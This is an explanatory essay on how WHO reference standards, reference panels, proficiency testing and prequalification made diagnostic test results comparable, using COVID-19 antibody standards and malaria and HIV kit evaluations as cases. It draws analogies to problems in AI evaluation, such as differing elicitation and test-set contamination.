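# International reference standards for diagnostic tests, and their lessons for shared AI evaluation

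## Why can the same test give different answers in different countries?

A diagnostic test looks for signs of a disease in blood, saliva or other material from the body. Since the 1890s, scientists and health bodies have worked to make test results comparable across countries, using stored samples that fix a common unit, panels of samples for comparing rival products, blind checks on laboratories, and an assessment by the World Health Organization (WHO) that guides buyers. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) models face a similar problem, because two testers can publish different scores for the same model. Whether the medical methods hold lessons for AI depends on which fault each method corrects.

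Suppose a nurse draws a tube of blood from a man with a viral infection, divides it into three, and sends the parts to laboratories in three countries. The first laboratory reports 400 units of virus per millilitre, the second reports 50 units, and the third finds no virus. His doctor cannot tell which laboratory is right, or even whether the first two disagree.

### Units, kits and laboratory practice

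Laboratories in two countries may report different numbers for the same amount of a substance because they use different units. Many biological substances are too complex to weigh or define chemically, so a laboratory tests the patient's sample alongside a sample of its own and reports the ratio in units it chose. If one laboratory's unit is eight times the size of another's, a result of 50 from the first is the same amount as 400 from the second.

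This happened on a large scale during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Lack of harmonisation in immunological data*, Shaver, Colijn and colleagues (2026) tried to combine more than 200 studies of the strength of immune responses to vaccination. They found 29 different tests of how well antibodies block the virus, with results in more than 22 units, and had great difficulty pooling the data. Tests for the virus itself also varied. These tests copy the virus's genetic material in cycles, and some laboratories report the number of cycles needed to produce a signal as a rough guide to the amount of virus. *Standardization of SARS-CoV-2 Cycle Threshold Values* reports that when Buchta and colleagues compared results for five identical samples on 101 testing platforms, 36.5% of the tests were at least two cycles from the mean. Since each cycle can double the material, two cycles can mean a fourfold difference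 in the apparent amount.

Laboratories can fix mismatched units by calibrating their tests against a reference standard, a stored sample with an agreed value. WHO usually states that value in International Units. Coxon, Longstaff and Burns (2019), in *Applying the science of measurement to biology*, compare the process to checking a ruler, whose maker can trace its 30 centimetres back to the definition of the metre. An International Unit has no such definition behind it and exists only in the stored sample. Its size is arbitrary, which does no harm as long as everyone uses the same unit. But laboratories may not adopt a standard that arrives late. WHO issued its first standard for COVID-19 antibodies in December 2020, when many laboratories had already validated their own methods, and Shaver and colleagues think the cost and delay of recalibrating put some of them off.

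The third laboratory's result may have been negative because it used a different kit, since a difference in units could not explain that result. A kit is the manufactured pack of chemicals, device and instructions for running a test. Kits for the same disease can detect different parts of a virus, or different antibodies against it, and some can detect smaller amounts than others.

Results can also depend on the population being tested. Kosack, Page and colleagues (*Towards more accurate HIV testing in sub-Saharan Africa*, 2017) ran eight rapid HIV kits in a single laboratory in Antwerp, on 2,785 samples from six sites in five African countries. One kit gave correct negative results for 99.8% of the uninfected people from Douala, Cameroon, but for only 77.0% of those from one site in Uganda. Because the same laboratory ran every test, differences in staff skill, kit storage or procedure cannot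 explain the gap, and differences between the populations are the most likely explanation.

Laboratories deal with differences between kits by comparing them on a reference panel, a set of well-characterised positive and negative samples. WHO's *HIV Assays* (2009) reported on five rapid kits tested on a panel of 769 samples: 315 from Europe, 214 from Latin America, 140 from Asia and 100 from Africa. Only 55 of the 455 HIV-negative samples were African. A kit that gave false positives on 23% of those 55, and on none of the others, would still have been right on about 97% of the negative samples, so a fault that affects one region can easily be missed in the overall result.

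Alternatively, the third laboratory may have had a good kit but made a mistake. NRL's *Post Market Monitoring of In-vitro Diagnostic Devices* (2023), by an Australian reference laboratory, describes kits stored in warehouses in unsuitable climates and operators who do not follow the instructions. In Beijing, organisers sent COVID-19 samples to laboratories in five rounds between February and June 2022. *Assessing the comparability of cycle threshold values* traces most of the wrong results to data-entry errors, mixed-up samples and poor handling by staff, though a few laboratories missed weak samples because their methods were less sensitive.

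The Beijing rounds were a form of proficiency testing, also called external quality assessment. An organiser regularly sends the same samples to many laboratories and compares their results with one another or with an assigned value. Interlaboratory comparison is the broader term for any exercise in which several laboratories test the same samples. WHO's 2009 report advised every HIV laboratory to take part in proficiency testing at least once a year. The practice is much rarer outside laboratories, and most sites that test people in clinics or in the community belong to no regular scheme, according to NRL.

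Even with a common unit, a fair comparison of kits and careful laboratories, a health ministry has to decide which kit to buy. In rich countries a regulator does much of this work. *The Manufacturers' Perspective on World Health Organization Prequalification of In Vitro Diagnostics* (Morin, Bazarova and colleagues, 2017) points out that many poorer countries have no regulator, or one that does not enforce strict rules for diagnostics. Unvalidated malaria kits, for example, were sold widely. WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026) reports that 70% of countries have inadequate or weak oversight of medicines and vaccines, and that oversight of diagnostics is worse.

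Prequalification, WHO's assessment of whether a health product is good enough for UN agencies and countries to buy, meets this need. WHO is not a regulator and cannot license a kit for sale anywhere, so the assessment's influence comes from the buyers who rely on it. In the procedure that took effect in January 2026, WHO (2025) describes the assessment as guidance for purchasing decisions and says it is not an approval or endorsement.

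### How accurate is a test?

Two numbers describe a kit's accuracy. Suppose that a laboratory tries a kit on 100 people with an infection and 100 people without it, again in an invented example:

| | 100 infected people | 100 uninfected people |
|---|---|---|
| Kit gives a positive result | 95 | 2 |
| Kit gives a negative result | 5 | 98 |

Sensitivity is the share of infected people who test positive, here 95%, and specificity is the share of uninfected people who test negative, here 98%. Measuring either one requires knowing who is really infected. The best available method of establishing this is called the ground truth, and WHO's HIV evaluations used a combination of established laboratory tests.

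Neither sensitivity nor specificity means much alone. A kit that gave everybody a positive result would have a sensitivity of 100% but be useless. Such kits do reach the market. *Comparative sensitivity evaluation for 122 CE-marked rapid diagnostic tests* (Scheiblauer, Filomena and colleagues, 2021) examined COVID-19 kits that carried the European conformity mark. *Author's correction for Euro Surveill. 2021;26(44)* (2022) clarifies that two of them had reacted to every sample, including the negative controls. The original table had listed both at 0% sensitivity, the same as kits that gave only negative results.

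Smaller trials also give less certain estimates of a test's sensitivity. If a test detects 95 out of 100 infected people, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. When a kit in WHO's HIV evaluation detected all 314 positive samples, the range was 98.8% to 100%.

A patient with a positive result wants to know something else: how likely is it that I am infected? The answer, which statisticians call the positive predictive value, depends on how common the infection is (its prevalence):

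positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [(prevalence × sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

In the invented trial, half the people were infected, and 95 of the 97 positive results were correct, or 98%. In a country where one person in 100 is infected, testing 10,000 people with the same kit would find 95 of the 100 infected but also flag 198 of the 9,900 uninfected, so only 95 of 293 positive results would be correct, about 32%. The same happens with better kits. For one with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99.3%, WHO calculated that 94.4% of positive results would be correct where a tenth of people have HIV, and 60.5% where one in 100 does. A positive result from the same kit, used with equal care, can therefore be more reliable in one country than in another, which is why laboratories confirm a positive HIV result with a second and sometimes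 a third test.

Sensitivity also depends on which infected people are in the trial. Every test has a limit of detection, the lowest concentration it can reliably detect. Laboratories estimate it by diluting a sample of known strength step by step and testing each dilution many times. The limit is usually the concentration at which 95% of the repeats come back positive. If a trial is full of people with heavy infections, their samples will seldom be near that limit, and a weak kit can do well. Early infections are harder to detect. All five kits in WHO's HIV report detected at least 99.4% of the positive samples in the main panel. WHO then tested the kits on series of samples taken at intervals early in infection. In one series, four kits reacted to the first sample, while the other kit missed all five samples, including the last, taken 31 days after the first.

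Finally, a kit's performance can vary between production lots, each made in a single run, because a change in raw materials can affect how well the kit works. WHO tested at least two lots of each HIV kit. For certain high-risk tests, the European Union and the United States require an independent laboratory to check each new lot before sale, but NRL notes that most other countries do not.

### A short timeline

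- 1897: The German scientist Paul Ehrlich published a method for measuring the strength of diphtheria antitoxin, a treatment made from the blood serum of horses. Garrison, Morton and Norman, in *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*, date the idea of biological standardisation from this paper. The need was practical. As Rampling, Page and Horby (2019), in *International Biological Reference Preparations for Epidemic Infectious Diseases*, recount, production had succeeded in France but had yielded an ineffective serum in England. Ehrlich's solution was to express the strength of every batch relative to one standard serum.

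- 1921 to 1937: Ehrlich's institute in Frankfurt looked after the standard until the First World War cut it off from other countries, which then adopted rival units. *International health work* (2011) describes how the League of Nations brought experts from both sides of the war together in December 1921 and how they chose a Copenhagen institute as the new caretaker. International Units followed for diphtheria antitoxin in 1922, insulin in 1925 and tetanus antitoxin in 1928, according to Gupta, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Fifty years of advancing biologicals and beyond*. Adoption took time: The Spectator (1929) complained that doctors were often unsure how strong a serum was because units still differed between countries. By 1937 the League could count 31 countries that had officially adopted its units.

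- 1947: WHO's Expert Committee on Biological Standardization, which still oversees the reference standards, held its first meeting. WHO's *Expert Committee on Biological Standardization* gives this as the founding year, while Gupta and colleagues place the decision to create the committee in 1946.

- 1988: WHO began to evaluate commercial HIV test kits, with the laboratory work in Antwerp, so that it could advise governments on which to use. It published the first report in March 1989.

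- 2010: Prequalification of diagnostics began. It grew out of the 1988 programme and followed a model that WHO had used for vaccines since 1987.

### The vocabulary of AI evaluation

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of data to produce text, code, images or actions. Its developers do not program its abilities directly, so they and others have to test what it can do and how it behaves. The person or body that tests it is called an evaluator, and may be inside or outside the company that made the model. The evaluator uses a test set, which consists of questions or tasks and rules for scoring the answers. For instance, a test set might hold 200 programming problems, and the score would be the share that the model solves.

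Suppose three evaluators give a model those 200 problems and report scores of 70%, 55% and 40%. One evaluator may have let the model run its code and try each problem ten times, while another allowed a single attempt without tools. These two evaluators would differ in their elicitation, which is the prompts, tools and computing budget used to bring out what a model can do. Both of their scores could be accurate for different conditions of use. The third evaluator may have applied a stricter scoring rule, or its software may have marked correct answers as wrong.

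A high score can also be misleading. Developers gather much of their training data from the internet, where published test questions and answers circulate. If a model is trained on these, it may reproduce answers it could not have worked out, in which case its score overstates its ability on new problems. Evaluators call this contamination. A kit cannot memorise a panel, but a manufacturer that knew the samples in advance could adjust a kit to suit them.

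Each main element of AI evaluation appears to have a counterpart in diagnostic testing, but the resemblance could fail in several places. For example, AI models may be less stable than test kits. After what WHO calls "design lock-down", a manufacturer may change a kit only through a documented process, whereas an AI developer can update a model without changing its name. The table presents the comparison as an untested hypothesis, with a condition that each pairing would have to meet.

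| Diagnostic testing | AI evaluation | Condition for the comparison to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Kit | Model | People use the same version that the evaluator tested |
| Reference panel | Test set | The tasks resemble real use, and the model did not train on them |
| Laboratory | Evaluator | Evaluators who follow the same procedure obtain similar scores |

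## How does a shared reference sample put laboratories on one scale?

Calibrating a test against a reference standard takes only simple arithmetic. Suppose two laboratories measure the antibodies in a patient's blood by diluting a sample step by step and checking at each step whether it still stops a virus from infecting cells. At laboratory A the sample works up to a 320-fold dilution, and at laboratory B only up to an 80-fold one. Scientists call such a reading a titre. B may have used more virus, or a stricter definition of success. Both laboratories then put a reference standard, with an agreed value of 1,000 units per millilitre, through the same procedure:

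| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading for the patient | 320 | 80 |
| Reading for the standard | 640 | 160 |
| Patient ÷ standard | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Result in units per millilitre | 500 | 500 |

Each laboratory has made the same calculation:

result = (patient's reading ÷ standard's reading) × agreed value of the standard

B's method gives readings a quarter the size of A's for both the patient's sample and the standard, so the difference cancels out. This works only if the method under-reads both by the same factor. Many tests for COVID-19 antibodies did not meet this condition, and they continued to disagree after calibration. Mistakes in preparing just one of the samples do not cancel either. If a technician at B dilutes the patient's sample wrongly, the final result will be wrong by the same proportion, and if she dilutes the standard wrongly, every result she calculates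 from it will be wrong.

### Making an International Standard

An International Standard is a single batch of identical containers, often a few thousand. WHO's manual on antibody standards (2022) describes how to prepare one. The organisers look for source material that resembles the samples laboratories will test. For antibodies this is usually plasma, the liquid part of blood, from people who have recovered from the disease or been vaccinated. Infection produces antibodies against many parts of a virus, and vaccination only against the parts in the vaccine, so the choice of donors affects which antibodies the standard contains. Technicians check each donation for infections such as HIV and hepatitis, mix the donations thoroughly, and fill the containers so evenly that the amounts typically vary by only 0.25%.

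Freeze-drying then makes the material stable enough to store for years and post around the world. For the COVID-19 antibody standard, technicians froze the plasma at −50°C for four hours and dried it in a vacuum at −35°C for 40 hours. They warmed it to 25°C over another ten hours, dried it again, and filled the containers with dry nitrogen to keep out moisture. WHO prefers flame-sealed glass ampoules because standards may keep less well in vials with rubber stoppers.

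Laboratories around the world, usually 15 to 30 of them, then test the candidate alongside other samples in a collaborative study, using their own methods. Statisticians check whether the laboratories' results agree better when expressed relative to the candidate. WHO's Expert Committee on Biological Standardization reviews the study and decides whether to adopt the material and what value to give it. The value of a first standard has no margin of error, because no higher standard exists to measure it against.

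The antibodies in a person's blood are a mixture of many molecules, which attach to different parts of the virus and differ in how well they block it. Two people with the same weight of antibody could therefore have very different protection. Knezevic, Mattiuzzo and colleagues (2022), in *WHO International Standard for evaluation of the antibody response to COVID-19 vaccines*, explain that WHO chose an arbitrary unit because the molecules share a biological effect, neutralisation, which means stopping the virus from infecting cells. The unit measures the size of that effect, so laboratories don't need to know exactly which antibodies a sample contains. A physical unit makes more sense where chemists can define the substance exactly, as they can for HbA1c, the blood measure that doctors use to follow diabetes.

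The laboratory that keeps the standard ships it to users, but one batch cannot supply every laboratory every day. WHO therefore asks users to save it for calibrating secondary standards, which national authorities and manufacturers can make in larger quantities. Secondary standards in turn calibrate the samples that laboratories use routinely, and each calibration step adds some uncertainty.

### The COVID-19 antibody standard

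In 2020, developers of COVID-19 vaccines began to publish antibody results from early trials. Some came from neutralisation tests, like the one in the invented example. Others came from binding tests, which measure how much antibody sticks to a piece of the virus, whether or not it blocks infection. Knezevic and colleagues compared the average results for three vaccines that used similar technology:

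| Vaccine developer | Binding test | Neutralisation test |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford University, with AstraZeneca | 157 | 218 or 51, depending on the method |
| CanSino Biologics | 571 to 657 | 18 to 20 |
| Gamaleya Institute | 11,143 to 14,703 | 46 to 49 |

The Gamaleya vaccine looks at least 70 times as strong as Oxford's on the binding figures, but no stronger on the neutralisation figures. Neither comparison means anything, because the trials used different methods and units and took samples at different times. All three vaccines clearly produced antibodies, but nobody could tell which produced the most.

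Even results from one trial were hard to compare. Four weeks after the first dose of the Oxford vaccine, one neutralisation test detected antibodies in every participant and another detected them in 91%. At eight weeks, a separate laboratory, which counted a sample as positive only if it blocked the virus completely, detected them in 62% of participants who had received one dose. Antibody levels might have fallen between the two dates, or the stricter test might explain the whole difference.

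Work on a common standard was already under way, and the collaborative study began in July 2020. The candidate, catalogue number 20/136, was plasma pooled from 11 people who had recovered from COVID-19. According to the expert committee's report, published by WHO, 44 laboratories in 15 countries took part, although a summary page from WHO (2020) gives the number as 51. They used 125 methods, including 78 ELISAs, a common type of binding test, and 27 neutralisation tests. The laboratories did not know which of their samples was the candidate.

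When the organisers expressed the neutralisation results relative to the candidate, the spread between laboratories narrowed for every positive sample except the two weakest, probably because those were close to the limit of detection. The spread narrowed even more for the ELISAs, which had started with a wide range of units. With few exceptions, the methods had also put the samples in a companion reference panel in the right order of strength, so the laboratories disagreed mostly about the numbers, which is the kind of disagreement that calibration can fix.

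In a separate exercise, twelve European laboratories tested 15 plasma samples without knowing what they were, and their raw neutralisation results differed almost 100-fold. *SARS-CoV-2 neutralising antibody testing in Europe* (2021) reports that calibration against a reference reagent cut the variability between laboratories about tenfold.

The expert committee adopted 20/136 in December 2020. WHO's *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* gives its value as 250 International Units per ampoule, or 1,000 per millilitre when the contents are dissolved in a quarter of a millilitre of water. The value applied only to neutralisation. The committee wanted more data before it assigned International Units for binding tests, so laboratories running those tests used "binding antibody units" in the meantime, with a separate unit for each viral protein. The standard contained 1,000 of each per millilitre. A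 result of 300 units against one protein therefore doesn't measure the same thing as 300 against another.

### Why calibrated kits still disagreed

Manufacturers soon sold kits that reported results in WHO's units. Girl, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *Side-By-Side Evaluation of Three Commercial ELISAs*, ran three of them on the same 50 blood samples, taken from vaccinated people three weeks after their second dose. All three detect antibodies against the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, but they use different versions of it:

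| Kit | Form of the spike protein | Median result, units per millilitre |
|---|---|---|
| DeMediTec | Whole, in groups of three as on the virus | 5,587 |
| Euroimmun | One section, called S1 | 2,198 |
| Virion Serion | Whole | 1,140 |

The manufacturers had kept their own units and supplied conversion factors, such as 4.5 for DeMediTec's kit and 2.1 for Virion Serion's. Better factors could have brought the medians together, but the kits also ranked people's antibody levels differently. Girl and colleagues compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.51 between DeMediTec and Euroimmun, 0.45 between DeMediTec and Virion Serion, and 0.01 between Euroimmun and Virion Serion. No conversion factor could have made the last two kits' results match, because multiplying all of a kit's results by the same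 number doesn't change their order.

The most likely explanation is that the kits were measuring different antibodies. A standard might contain antibodies against two parts of a virus, with one kit detecting only the first kind and another only the second. If both manufacturers set the standard at 1,000, a patient who has twice as much of the first antibody as the standard and half as much of the second will get 2,000 from one kit and 500 from the other, even though both kits are working correctly.

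Real samples differ in their mix of antibodies. The National Institute for Biological Standards and Control (NIBSC), the British laboratory that looks after the COVID-19 standard, also supplies the companion panel. NIBSC lists one sample in the panel at 95 units of neutralising antibody and another at 44, a ratio of about two to one. For antibodies against the nucleoprotein, a protein inside the virus, the same samples have 146 and 12 units, a ratio of about twelve to one.

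Differences in the target may not explain everything that Girl and colleagues found. The DeMediTec and Virion Serion kits both use the whole spike, yet their medians were almost five times apart. Grouping the protein in threes could change which antibodies attach to it, but a badly chosen conversion factor could also have contributed. A comparison of 50 samples in one laboratory cannot distinguish between these explanations.

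A reference sample has to be commutable, which means that it behaves in every test method as real patient samples do. Otherwise, calibration can leave results as far apart as before, or move them further apart. (The same condition would apply to a reference model for calibrating AI evaluators.) Whether a standard meets the condition can depend on whose blood the laboratory is testing, as Dittadi (2022), in *Harmonization of Determination of SARS-CoV-2 Antibodies*, found with two kits at a hospital laboratory near Venice. He divided one kit's result by the other's for each sample, so that a ratio of 1 meant perfect agreement:

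| Samples from | Median ratio before calibration | Median ratio after calibration | Range of the middle 80% after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 patients | 3.01 | 2.23 | 1.1 to 5.6 |
| Vaccinated people, after one dose | 1.89 | 1.4 | 0.93 to 2.1 |
| Vaccinated people, after two doses | 1.3 to 1.47 | 0.98 | 0.78 to 1.39 |

The standard worked well for people who had received two doses and badly for patients, even though WHO had made it from patients' plasma. Time since infection seems to have mattered. In 13 samples taken more than 200 days after symptoms began, the median ratio was 1.1, and the spread was close to that of the fully vaccinated group. Dittadi suggests that a person's antibodies vary widely at first and become more alike over the following months, so kits with different targets come to measure much the same thing. This would make the standard useful for following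 vaccinated people but much less useful for deciding on treatment early in an infection. Even among vaccinated people, though, a third kit still differed from the other two by about 40%.

### Nasal antibodies

Researchers studying nasal vaccines need to measure antibodies in nasal fluid, but for several years the only WHO standard they could use came from blood. *Exploring the standardization of human nasal antibody measurements* (Zhang, Fu et al., 2025) showed that blood was the wrong material. About 80% of the antibodies in blood are IgG, a type made of single units, while about 86% of those in the nose are secretory IgA, which has two or more units joined.

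Because of this difference, the two fluids respond differently to dilution. A laboratory that dilutes a sample 16-fold and multiplies the reading by 16 should get the original value. When the researchers calibrated nasal samples against a blood sample, however, the result depended on the dilution. The same nasal sample appeared to contain up to 3.8 times as much antibody at a low dilution as at a high one. When they calibrated blood against nasal fluid, the difference was as much as tenfold.

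Zhang and colleagues also ran a standard check for commutability. They measured 30 nasal samples by two methods and plotted one set of results against the other. They then fitted a line through the points, with a band around it expected to contain about 95% of further nasal samples. A commutable standard should fall inside the band. Two pools of nasal fluid did, but blood samples at the higher of two concentrations fell well outside.

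Seven Chinese laboratories then tested the candidate standards. The study describes the spread between laboratories with the geometric coefficient of variation:

variation = (10^s − 1) × 100%

Here s is the standard deviation of the results after conversion to base-10 logarithms. A variation of 100% means that a laboratory one standard deviation above the average reports twice the average value. For the better pool, which came from 11 donors, the figures were:

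| Method and virus strain | Variation before standardisation | Variation after standardisation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared method, XBB.1.5 | 14–26% | 4–13% |
| Laboratories' own methods, XBB.1.5 | 81–127% | 3–35% |
| Laboratories' own methods, original strain | 150–314% | 4–22% |

Before standardisation, variation was as high as 314%, meaning that a laboratory one standard deviation above the average reported about four times the average value. After standardisation, the highest variation was 35%, which would put such a laboratory at about 1.35 times the average. These are large improvements, but at most four of the seven laboratories supplied results from methods other than the shared one. Laboratories that used the shared method agreed fairly well even before calibration. The shared procedure had already removed much of the disagreement, and the standard mattered most for laboratories that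 used their own methods.

The study also tested a single purified antibody as a standard. The researchers could measure out exactly 2.75 micrograms per vial, but the antibody reduced disagreement between laboratories less than the pool did, leaving a variation of up to 64%. The antibody also attached poorly to JN.1, a newer variant of the virus. These results support WHO's preference for a mixture that resembles patients' samples over a purer, more easily defined material. China adopted the 11-donor pool as a national standard, at 1,000 units per millilitre.

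### Delay, shortage and replacement

WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but laboratories could not order the antibody standard until 18 December. Organisers need time to find enough recovered donors and run a collaborative study, but vaccine developers could not wait. About three months after the declaration, NIBSC and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, began to supply an interim reagent called 20/130, made of plasma from a single recovered patient.

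Laboratories could compare their results with the interim reagent straight away, and WHO included the reagent in the later collaborative study so that laboratories could convert those results to International Units. The study estimated the reagent's neutralising strength at 1,300 International Units per millilitre, with a plausible range of 981 to 1,719. A laboratory that had found a volunteer's antibodies to be half as strong as the reagent could now report 650 International Units per millilitre. More than 250 users had received the reagent and could convert their data this way.

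The conversion was less reliable for binding tests. The reagent contained 476 units of antibody against the spike and 747 against the nucleoprotein, but the plausible range for the nucleoprotein figure was 214 to 2,606. Converting an old result also requires knowing which test produced it, and published papers often do not give enough detail. Shaver and colleagues found that 94% of the vaccine studies they reviewed did not adequately report laboratory methods, such as the type of test and how the laboratory stored its samples.

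The standard ran out quickly. By July 2021 NIBSC had shipped more than 2,400 ampoules to 581 customers in 46 countries, and the stock was gone by August, according to WHO (2022). WHO expected the material to stay stable, losing only 0.288% of its strength a year at −20°C. After a workshop that October, COVAX (2021), the international vaccine-sharing programme, noted that laboratories could still use the International Unit through secondary standards that already had a value in it.

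China's experience shows why those links matter. China adopted a national standard in September 2020, three months before WHO adopted its own, and both were set at 1,000 units per millilitre. Nobody had calibrated one against the other, so the two units could have been quite different sizes. When China's stock ran low, nine laboratories tested possible replacements alongside WHO's standard, 20/136. *Establishment of national standard for anti-SARS-Cov-2 neutralizing antibody in China* (Guan, Mao and colleagues, 2023) reports that the new national standard contains 580 International Units per millilitre, with a range of 460 to 740 in tests with live virus.

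WHO replaces its own standards in a similar way. Laboratories test the old and new material side by side and give the new batch a value in the existing unit, so the unit can outlast any particular sample. But small errors can build up. If three replacements in a row were each given a value 5% too high, the unit would shift by about 16%, so WHO advises against frequent replacement. According to NIBSC's *2nd International Standard for anti-SARS-CoV-2 immunoglobulin* (2022), the replacement for 20/136 consists of plasma from seven people who recovered in the United Kingdom between May and August 2020. NIBSC chose donations with antibody levels like those of the first standard. Its instructions for users are dated December 2022, about 16 months after the first batch ran out.

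Plasma from 2020 keeps the unit steady, but the virus has changed since then. *Assessment of the Biological Impact of SARS-CoV-2 Genetic Variation* reports that another pool of plasma from early in the pandemic was 420 times weaker against the BA.4 variant than against the original virus. Guan and colleagues found that calibration can also work less well with a new variant. In live-virus tests with the original strain, China's new standard reduced the disagreement between laboratories for all six of the other positive samples. With the Delta variant, it increased the disagreement for five of the six, and the exception was plasma from people who had recovered from Delta.

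## How does a reference panel show which test kits work?

Many test kits give only a positive or negative result, so there is no number to calibrate against a reference standard. To choose between such kits, buyers need someone to test them all on the same samples. WHO did this for malaria kits from 2008 to 2018 and published each kit's results by name.

Rapid malaria kits came onto the market in the early 1990s. A health worker puts a little of the patient's blood on a strip, and a line appears within half an hour if antibodies on the strip bind to a protein from the parasite. The kits need no microscope or electricity, so they suit remote clinics. But according to *A review of the WHO malaria rapid diagnostic test product testing programme* (Cunningham, Jones and colleagues, 2019), the market grew quickly in the early 2000s, and reports from the field conflicted on how well the kits worked.

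### Building the malaria panel

WHO and its partners collected blood from malaria patients in 12 countries in Africa, Asia and South America. Laboratories examined each sample under a microscope and analysed the parasite's genetic material to confirm that the patient had only one species of parasite. They accepted samples with either *Plasmodium falciparum*, which causes over 90% of cases in sub-Saharan Africa, or *Plasmodium vivax*. They also measured the three proteins that kits detect. HRP2 comes only from *P. falciparum*, while LDH and aldolase come from all the main malaria parasites that infect people.

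The laboratories then diluted each sample to two strengths, 200 and 2,000 parasites per microlitre (a millionth of a litre). The weaker dilution better distinguishes good kits from very good ones. In *Pan-Plasmodium band sensitivity for Plasmodium falciparum detection* (Gatton, Rees-Channer and colleagues, 2015), 18 kits that met WHO's criteria gave a positive result in 99.7% of tests on the stronger *P. falciparum* samples. At 200 parasites per microlitre, the average fell to 92.3%, and individual kits ranged from 81.8% to 96.9%.

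Two samples with the same number of parasites can still differ in difficulty, because the kits detect proteins and some parasites produce more protein than others. Nearly all the samples with at least 4 nanograms of HRP2 per millilitre gave a positive result in over 95% of tests for that protein. Below that level the rate dropped quickly. This mattered when a sample ran out. The organisers replaced it with a new one and checked that the spread of protein concentrations across the panel had not changed, so that a kit tested in 2016 faced a panel about as hard as a kit tested in 2008. By the fifth round they had used 157 *P. falciparum* samples to fill about 100 places. (Anyone who retires leaked questions from an AI test set has the same problem to solve.)

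Each participating manufacturer sent more than 1,000 tests from two production lots to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which did the laboratory work. Each kit first had to detect at least 80% of 20 samples of laboratory-grown parasites at the stronger dilution. Kits that passed moved on to the main panel of about 100 samples of *P. falciparum*, 35 of *P. vivax* and 100 without malaria. Half of the malaria-free samples contained other infections or immune factors that might confuse a kit.

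Two technicians read every test, the second without knowing the first one's result. Only the first reading counted, and it was taken at the earliest time the manufacturer's instructions allowed. In the first round the later reading was often more accurate, so many manufacturers changed the recommended wait from 15 minutes to 20, a cheap improvement that didn't require a new product.

In the fourth round, a kit made by Humasis detected every *P. falciparum* sample, but the malaria-free samples showed that it also gave false positives in 97.8% of tests on blood from healthy people. Humasis resubmitted the kit in the next round, and it detected 90% of the samples with a false positive rate of 0.9%.

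### The panel detection score

WHO ranked the kits by panel detection score, a stricter measure than ordinary sensitivity, which is the share of tests that come back positive. The laboratory ran four tests on each sample at 200 parasites per microlitre, two from each lot, and counted the sample as detected only if all four were positive. The score is the percentage of samples detected.

If every test has the same chance *p* of detecting a sample, and one test's failure has no bearing on the next, then:

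expected score = p × p × p × p = p⁴

| Chance that a single test is positive | Expected panel detection score |
|---|---|
| 99% | 96% |
| 95% | 81% |
| 93% | 75% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 84% | 50% |

In 2009 WHO recommended that buyers choose kits with a score of at least 50%. A kit also had to give false positives less than 10% of the time and invalid results, where the strip's control line doesn't appear, less than 5% of the time. In 2012 WHO raised the minimum score to 75%. Under the assumptions behind the table, a single test then had to work about 93% of the time instead of 84%.

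But real failures are not independent. The weakest of the 18 kits in the 2015 study was positive in 81.8% of tests. If its failures were random, it would score about 45%, but it had passed the 75% threshold. Its failures must therefore have fallen mostly on the same few samples, probably the ones with the least protein.

Two kits with the same sensitivity can therefore have very different scores. Suppose one kit always misses the same ten samples out of 100, while another misses each sample a tenth of the time. Both are positive in 90% of tests, but the first scores 90% and the second about 66%. A clinic normally tests each patient once, so on these samples both kits would miss one infection in ten. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the score was meant to capture reproducibility as well as sensitivity. The score is useful for finding unreliable products, but it is a poor estimate of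 how many patients a kit will miss, especially because heavier infections are much easier to diagnose.

### Did the kits get better?

The laboratory carried out 332 evaluations over eight rounds. These covered 227 different products, since manufacturers sent some of them more than once. The results improved a great deal:

| | Round 1 (2008) | Round 8 (2016–2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Kits that met all the criteria | 11 of 41 (26.8%) | 27 of 34 (79.4%) |
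| Kits that scored at least 75% for *P. falciparum* | 18 of 41 (43.9%) | 30 of 34 (88.2%) |
| Kits that scored at least 75% for *P. vivax* | 6 of 25 (24.0%) | 22 of 24 (91.7%) |

Manufacturers had a strong reason to care about the score because, from 2009, all the major public buyers had policies of buying only malaria kits that WHO recommended. Kits with a score of at least 75% made up 23% of sales in 2007, 57% in 2009 and 78% in 2010. Most of this early increase probably came from buyers switching to good kits that already existed, since WHO published the first results in 2009 and manufacturers had little time to redesign their kits.

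The effect was much weaker where these buyers had no influence. Incardona, Serra-Casas and colleagues (2017), in *Global survey of malaria rapid diagnostic test (RDT) sales*, collected figures from 32 manufacturers, which sold 846 million tests between 2011 and 2014. The share that met WHO's criteria rose from 84% to 98% in the public sector but fell from 78% to 61% in the private sector. The tighter threshold, which the survey applied from 2012, caused part of the private sector's fall, but the share still fell between 2013 and 2014. Although private buyers accounted for only about 16% of sales, they bought 43 million tests that failed the criteria or had never been through the programme, compared with 32 million for public buyers.

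Government purchases also differed by who paid. Five of the eight countries that paid for all their kits themselves bought at least some that WHO did not recommend, compared with 13 of the 60 that received donor money. The comparison is rough because so few countries were self-funded, but it fits the view that donors' purchasing rules influenced buyers more than the published scores alone did.

The rise from 26.8% to 79.4% could have happened because manufacturers improved their kits or because weak kits disappeared. The 53 products that manufacturers chose to resubmit provide good evidence of improvement. Only 15 of them met all the criteria the first time, and 31 did at their latest evaluation. Their average score rose by 9.7 percentage points for *P. falciparum* and by 35.5 points for *P. vivax*. One widely known kit, Paracheck, went from 54.4% in the first round to 95.9% in the fourth.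 Manufacturers presumably resubmitted products they expected to do better, and a kit with an unlucky first result will tend to score higher the next time, but luck is unlikely to explain a gain of 35 points. In the survey by Incardona and colleagues, 42% of manufacturers said the programme had led them to change how they made or checked their kits.

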